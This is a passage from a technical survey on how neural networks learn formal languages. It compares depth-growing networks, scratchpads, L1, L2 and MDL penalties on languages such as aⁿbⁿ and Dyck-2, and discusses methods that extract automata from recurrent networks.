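Parity is difficult for a transformer partly because the number of layers stays fixed while the string grows. Pert and colleagues designed a network whose depth grows with the input. It turns each symbol into a vector, then merges neighbouring vectors in pairs, using the same weights in every round, until one vector remains. A string of 40 symbols takes six rounds and one of 500 takes nine. This design builds in the pairing shortcut, and the shared weights let the network apply what it learned on short strings to long ones.

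For this to work, how the symbols are grouped must not affect the result. Merging x with y and then with z should give the same vector as merging x with the combination of y and z. Pert and colleagues chose an operation and starting weights that favour this property but do not enforce it. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the network scored 100% on longer strings in 18 of 21 regular tasks, including parity. It scored 98.5%, 98.1% and 96.0% on the other three, which used brackets nested up to 6, 8 and 12 deep. Training on longer strings raised all three scores to at least 99.9%.

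Ordinary recurrent networks were less consistent. The LSTM scored 100% on parity but 60.3% on a task that tracks a position on a circle. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design that is faster to train in parallel, scored 53.4% on parity. Every network Pert and colleagues tried, including their own, was less accurate on ListOps, a test with nested operations on lists of numbers, when the inputs were longer than those in training.

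A transformer can also gain depth by writing intermediate results to what is often called a scratchpad. For parity, it can write down the parity of the string so far after reading each symbol. Each new entry then depends only on the previous entry and one input symbol, so its sensitivity is 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin note that the fragility they proved disappears with a scratchpad. Chen and colleagues list scratchpads and changes to the input format among the modifications that have made length generalisation possible on some tasks. But to train the network on correct intermediate entries, we must already know the target's states, which a labelled sample does not contain.

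Pretraining on large amounts of text may not remove the architecture's limits. Yang, Veseli and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Mayank Jobanputra and colleagues, *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?*, as evidence that C-RASP ultimately also bounds what large language models can do. They did not test language models on their own 125 languages, because the results would depend on the prompt format and the contents of the training data.

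## Adding a simplicity penalty to network training

Recurrent networks can merge states without a complexity penalty, but only when the initial weights are small enough and there is enough data. To avoid relying on these conditions, a designer can add a penalty to the training objective, making it loss + λ × complexity. The complexity of a DFA can be its number of states, but it is less clear what to count in a network.

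### What the usual penalties measure

The two standard penalties are L1, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2, the sum of their squares. L1 tends to push weights to exactly zero, which removes connections, while L2, the usual form of weight decay, keeps them all small.

Neither L1 nor L2 measures how much information a weight holds. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* illustrates this by encoding a string of bits, however long, as a single number below 1. The i-th bit b contributes (2b + 1)/4ⁱ, so the bits 1, 0, 1 become 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. A single weight could therefore hold the labels of a thousand training strings and still incur a smaller L1 or L2 penalty than a weight of 1. Gradient descent would probably never reach such a weight, but it can easily reach a milder version, in which many small weights are tuned to chance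 features of the training sample.

MDL penalises each weight according to the number of bits needed to write it down. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) write each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign followed by the numerator and the denominator. They encode each of these two whole numbers as a 1 for every binary digit it has, then a 0, then the number itself in binary, so that a decoder knows where it ends. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it becomes 1110101.

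| Weight | L1 | L2 | Bits in the fraction code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.1 = 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 0.02234 = 1117/50,000 | 0.02234 | 0.0005 | 57 |
| 127 | 127 | 16,129 | 19 |

L1 and L2 penalise a weight of 0.02234 less than a weight of 0.1, but the fraction code penalises it more than four times as much as 0.1. The last row matters even more in practice, because some exact rules need large weights.

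*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) mentions the simplest alternative code, which stores every weight in the same number of bits, so the description length is proportional to the number of weights. Once the architecture is fixed, this code gives all weight settings the same length, so it cannot favour one over another.

### A correct network that the usual objectives reject

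An LSTM can recognise aⁿbⁿ, the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, by counting. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap*, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir set the weights of such an LSTM by hand. The network reads a string symbol by symbol and gives the correct probability for every possible next symbol, whatever n is.

The count goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. The gates that preserve it have to be almost fully open, because a gate at 0.99 would lose about half of a stored count over 70 symbols. Opening them that far requires large inputs, so the hand-built network uses weights of 127 and 254. These weights are short to write down, but L1 and L2 penalise them very heavily.

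Lan and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, which included L1, L2, dropout (switching off random units during training) and early stopping (ending training when the error on held-out strings stops improving). The best was the LSTM described earlier, whose counting fails at 73 a's. It was trained with early stopping but without L1 or L2. They compared it with the hand-built network by varying each network's weights in two random directions and recording the lowest value of each objective.

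| Training objective | Lowest value near the hand-built network | Lowest value near the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1, λ = 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2, λ = 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Both networks fit the training strings almost equally well, so their ranking depends on the penalty. A smaller λ would narrow the gap under L1 and L2 but would give the correct network no advantage. Removing the penalty doesn't help either, because without early stopping another network reached a loss of 0.357, slightly below the correct network's, by fitting chance frequencies in the sample. Only MDL ranked the correct network first, although Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong network they did not examine could have a better MDL score.

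L2 can still help when the rule needs smaller weights than the table, as in the grokking experiments of Varma and colleagues. In the LSTM, the exact rule needs larger weights than an approximate one, so L2 favours the approximation. Parity in transformers may be similar, since Hahn and Rofin's bound requires either the weights or the magnification to grow with input length.

### Six languages, four objectives

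Abudy and colleagues extended the test to six languages, none of them regular:

- aⁿbⁿ, and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which requires two counters
- Dyck-1, the balanced strings of one kind of bracket, and Dyck-2, which has two kinds and requires a stack
- nested additions such as ((1+1)+(1+1))
- Toy English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

The networks learned to predict the next symbol from positive strings alone, 500 per language. Every run started from a "golden" network that already gave the right probabilities. Some of these networks came from earlier searches, and Abudy and colleagues built the ones for arithmetic and Toy English by hand. Because training starts from a correct network, the objective is at fault if training moves to a worse one.

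In the first experiment, a genetic algorithm searched for networks that scored better on the objective. It repeatedly picked two networks at random and replaced the worse one with a mutated copy of the better one. Mutations could add or remove units and connections, or change weights and activation functions. Each run had 500 populations of 500 networks and lasted up to 48 hours. The second experiment kept the architecture fixed and changed only weights and biases.

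The table shows the percentage of extra bits the final network needed to encode the test strings, compared with using the true probabilities. Each cell gives the result with a changeable architecture first and with a fixed one second. Even in the runs without a penalty, a network's description could be at most three times as long as the golden network's.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
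|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 11.4 / 0.1 | 13.0 / 0.2 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.5 / 1.1 | 10.7 / 1.2 | 15.1 / 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 16.1 / 2.8 | 21.3 / 11.2 | 12.5 / 19.5 |
| Arithmetic | −0.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 5.1 | 7.0 / 21.3 |
| Toy English | 2.0 / 0.8 | 12.6 / 12.7 | 21.0 / 39.3 | 39.4 / 38.4 |

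MDL had the smallest gap, or tied for it, in every row. All four objectives did about equally well on the two counting languages with a fixed architecture, but the differences were large on Dyck-2 and Toy English, and on most of the languages when the search could also add units. The test set stops at 40 symbols, so a network can gain a little by giving longer formulas too little probability. The small negative gap for arithmetic therefore does not mean that the network improved on the true rule.

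In the aⁿbⁿ run with L2 and a changeable architecture, the penalty reduced the sum of squared weights from 15.0 to 2.9, but the network's description grew from 139 to 600 bits. The new network encoded the training strings in 17 fewer bits than the golden network but did worse on the test strings. It had stored details of the sample in a larger number of small weights.

The percentages understate some of the failures. When the architecture could change, 16 of the 18 networks chosen without MDL gave zero probability to a symbol that could correctly come next. Their true scores were infinite, and Abudy and colleagues made them finite by replacing each zero with a tiny probability. One of the six MDL networks, the one for Toy English, had the same fault, so its gap of 2.0% does not reflect that it gives at least one valid sentence zero probability.

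Dyck-2 is a different kind of exception. MDL replaced the golden network, which takes 579 bits, with a 327-bit network that predicts slightly worse and needs only 9 more bits for the training strings. With 500 strings, the correct network therefore did not have the best MDL score, just as parity scored worse than a one-state machine in the earlier example with seven labels. The fixed-architecture run found an accurate network of 490 bits, but I estimate that it would need several thousand training strings to score better than the 327-bit one. So the claim by Abudy and colleagues that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations needs the qualification "given enough data".

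In a third experiment, Abudy and colleagues trained golden networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1 with gradient descent. They could not include MDL because it has no usable gradient. On Dyck-1 the gap started at 0.8% and rose to 1.0% with no penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1. The penalised networks also fitted the training strings worse than before, so the penalty was probably too strong. The experiment used only λ = 1, whereas a practitioner would try several values on held-out data. It is therefore weaker evidence against L1 and L2 than the genetic searches are.

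### Keeping a rule and finding it

Starting from a correct network tests whether an objective keeps the rule, not whether training can find it. The negative results are informative, because if L2 ranks a wrong network above the right one, a better search will only find the wrong one more reliably. The positive results are weaker evidence, and some of the golden networks were also likely to survive because MDL had produced them. The Dyck-1 network came from a genetic search under MDL, and the aⁿbⁿ network came from a 2022 project by Lan and others that used the same penalty. The hand-built networks are a fairer test. MDL cut their descriptions roughly in half, from 967 to 431 bits for arithmetic and from 870 to 414 for Toy English, though the shortened Toy English network has the error described above.

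The 2022 project provides some evidence about finding rules. Its MDL search produced networks for aⁿbⁿ and Dyck-1 that are correct at every length, but Abudy and colleagues report that it failed on Dyck-2 because the search was limited.

The tests also provide little evidence about long strings. For both Dyck languages, the test strings have at most 10 symbols, although training strings could have up to 200. For aⁿbⁿ, the test set includes strings far longer than those in training, but the score weights each string by its probability. If the longest training string has 20 a's, all longer strings together make up less than 0.1% of the score, so a network could miscount every one of them and still have a small gap. Each result comes from a single random seed, and the golden networks take fewer than 1,000 bits to describe.

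The largest practical obstacle is that the penalty has no gradient. A tiny change to a weight can completely change the fraction that represents it. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001 lengthens its encoding from 13 bits to 51, and moving it a little further may shorten the encoding again. Gradient descent needs a penalty that changes smoothly, so Abudy and colleagues had to use a genetic algorithm on 252 processor cores for networks that gradient descent could train on a personal computer in under an hour.

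*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a differentiable description-length objective for transformers. The objective favours a compressible solution that the researchers built by hand, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find such solutions. So even if a smooth penalty gives the right network a better score, training may still get stuck before reaching it.

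A description length can also be used after training, to measure a network rather than simplify it. One such measure is prequential regret, the total of a network's excess prediction errors, in bits, while it is still learning. Marty and colleagues measured how many bits a clue takes in much the same way. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, for a code based on the weights that the training algorithm tends to produce. The regret can therefore be used to compare how much two networks had to learn without choosing a code for fractions.

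### Building the automaton into the network

If the target is a regular language, we can make the network behave like an automaton instead of deciding how to penalise its weights. Minimising the automaton removes redundant states, and the number of remaining states measures complexity directly.

*Learning minimal automata with recurrent neural networks* (Aichernig, König and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty that grows when the network spreads probability over several states. After each symbol, the network gives a probability for each of k possible states and passes these probabilities to the next step. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the highest probability, multiplied by a small constant. Before multiplying, the penalty is 0.69 if two states each have a probability of 50%, and 0.01 if one state has a probability of 99%. After training, the program takes the most likely state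 at each step and reads off the transitions.

Aichernig and colleagues argue that this penalty also encourages the network to reuse states. But a network that is always certain pays nothing, however many states it uses, so the penalty is not a price on states. An outer loop puts more direct pressure on their number:

1. Build a prefix tree from the data and set k to its number of states.
2. Train the network until its automaton reproduces all the training data.
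3. Extract the automaton and minimise it.
4. Set k to the new number of states and train again, stopping when the number no longer falls.

Nearly all of the simplification usually happened in the first pass, through training and minimisation rather than the repeated lowering of k. For one Bluetooth chip, the nRF52832, the prefix trees for random data had about 14,000 states on average. All ten runs ended with the correct five-state machine, and nine reached it after the first pass.

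On the seven Tomita languages, every automaton that the method returned was correct, although some runs returned nothing until they had more training time. Results on the Bluetooth chips varied more. With data from L* queries, nine of ten runs for the CC2650 chip returned machines that fitted the data but had six or seven states instead of the correct five. Aichernig and colleagues then made the program use all ten training attempts in each pass instead of stopping at the first success. With this change, seven of ten runs found the correct machine, but the average time rose from about one hour to almost four. With random data for another chip, three of ten runs returned a machine of the right size with wrong transitions, because the data did not cover every transition.

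The training data in these experiments gave an output after every symbol. Like the data for the transformers trained to report a DFA's state, it provided more information than one label for a whole string.

Umili and Capobianco's network, DeepDFA, needs only one label per string. It stores a score for every possible transition, divides the scores by a temperature, and converts them into probabilities. If two possible next states have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12% at temperature 1, and 98% and 2% at temperature 0.5. Training starts at temperature 1 and lowers it slightly after each pass through the data, so the network gradually turns into a DFA. A standard algorithm then minimises the DFA.

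On random targets with a nominal size of 30 states, where the exact solver ran out of memory, DeepDFA reached 100% test accuracy in about 15 minutes. These figures are averages over only the best five of ten runs, so a user should expect to train several times. With 1% of the labels flipped, its average accuracy over all ten runs was between 93.6% and 99.6%, depending on the target. For targets with three symbols, the learned machines were clearly too large, averaging 37 states for a nominal 10 and 55 for a nominal 30. On the Tomita language that requires an even number of each letter, DeepDFA still scored 100% with 15% of the labels wrong.

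DeepDFA has no penalty on the number of states, and limiting the number in advance makes it less reliable. For a 20-state target, it worked best when it was allowed at least 70 states. Gradient descent seems to need the spare states to find a solution, and minimisation removes most of them afterwards.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) adds a final check to this approach. It trains a neural controller, uses a fixed rule to extract a discrete machine, and verifies that the machine agrees exactly with the target algorithm. This check requires a known target, so it can confirm that a training method works but cannot validate a rule learned from labels alone.

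### What to use today

For a small regular target with reliable labels, a neural network is rarely the best first choice. Aichernig and colleagues' method took 13 hours on average to learn the five-state CC2650 machine from random data. In Dell'Erba and colleagues' tests, which used different samples, solvers found machines for eight-state targets in a few seconds. State merging is also faster than training a network, and its results are easier to inspect.

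DeepDFA is worth trying when some labels are wrong or the target is too large for an exact solver. It makes sense to allow several times as many states as we expect the target to need, train from several random starting points and keep the model with the highest accuracy on held-out strings. The result is an ordinary DFA, so we can run all the tests described earlier on it.

An automaton-shaped network cannot learn unlimited counting or nesting. For small problems that require either, a genetic search under MDL is the best-supported option if enough computing time is available. The 2.0% gaps on Dyck-2 and Toy English are a reason to test the resulting network on rare and long strings before trusting it.

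No MDL penalty is ready for routine use on large networks. Weight decay remains a reasonable setting to tune, but the held-out set should include strings longer than those in training, because a value of λ chosen only on strings of the training length may favour an approximate rule. A low L1 or L2 score after training is not evidence that the network has found a simple rule.
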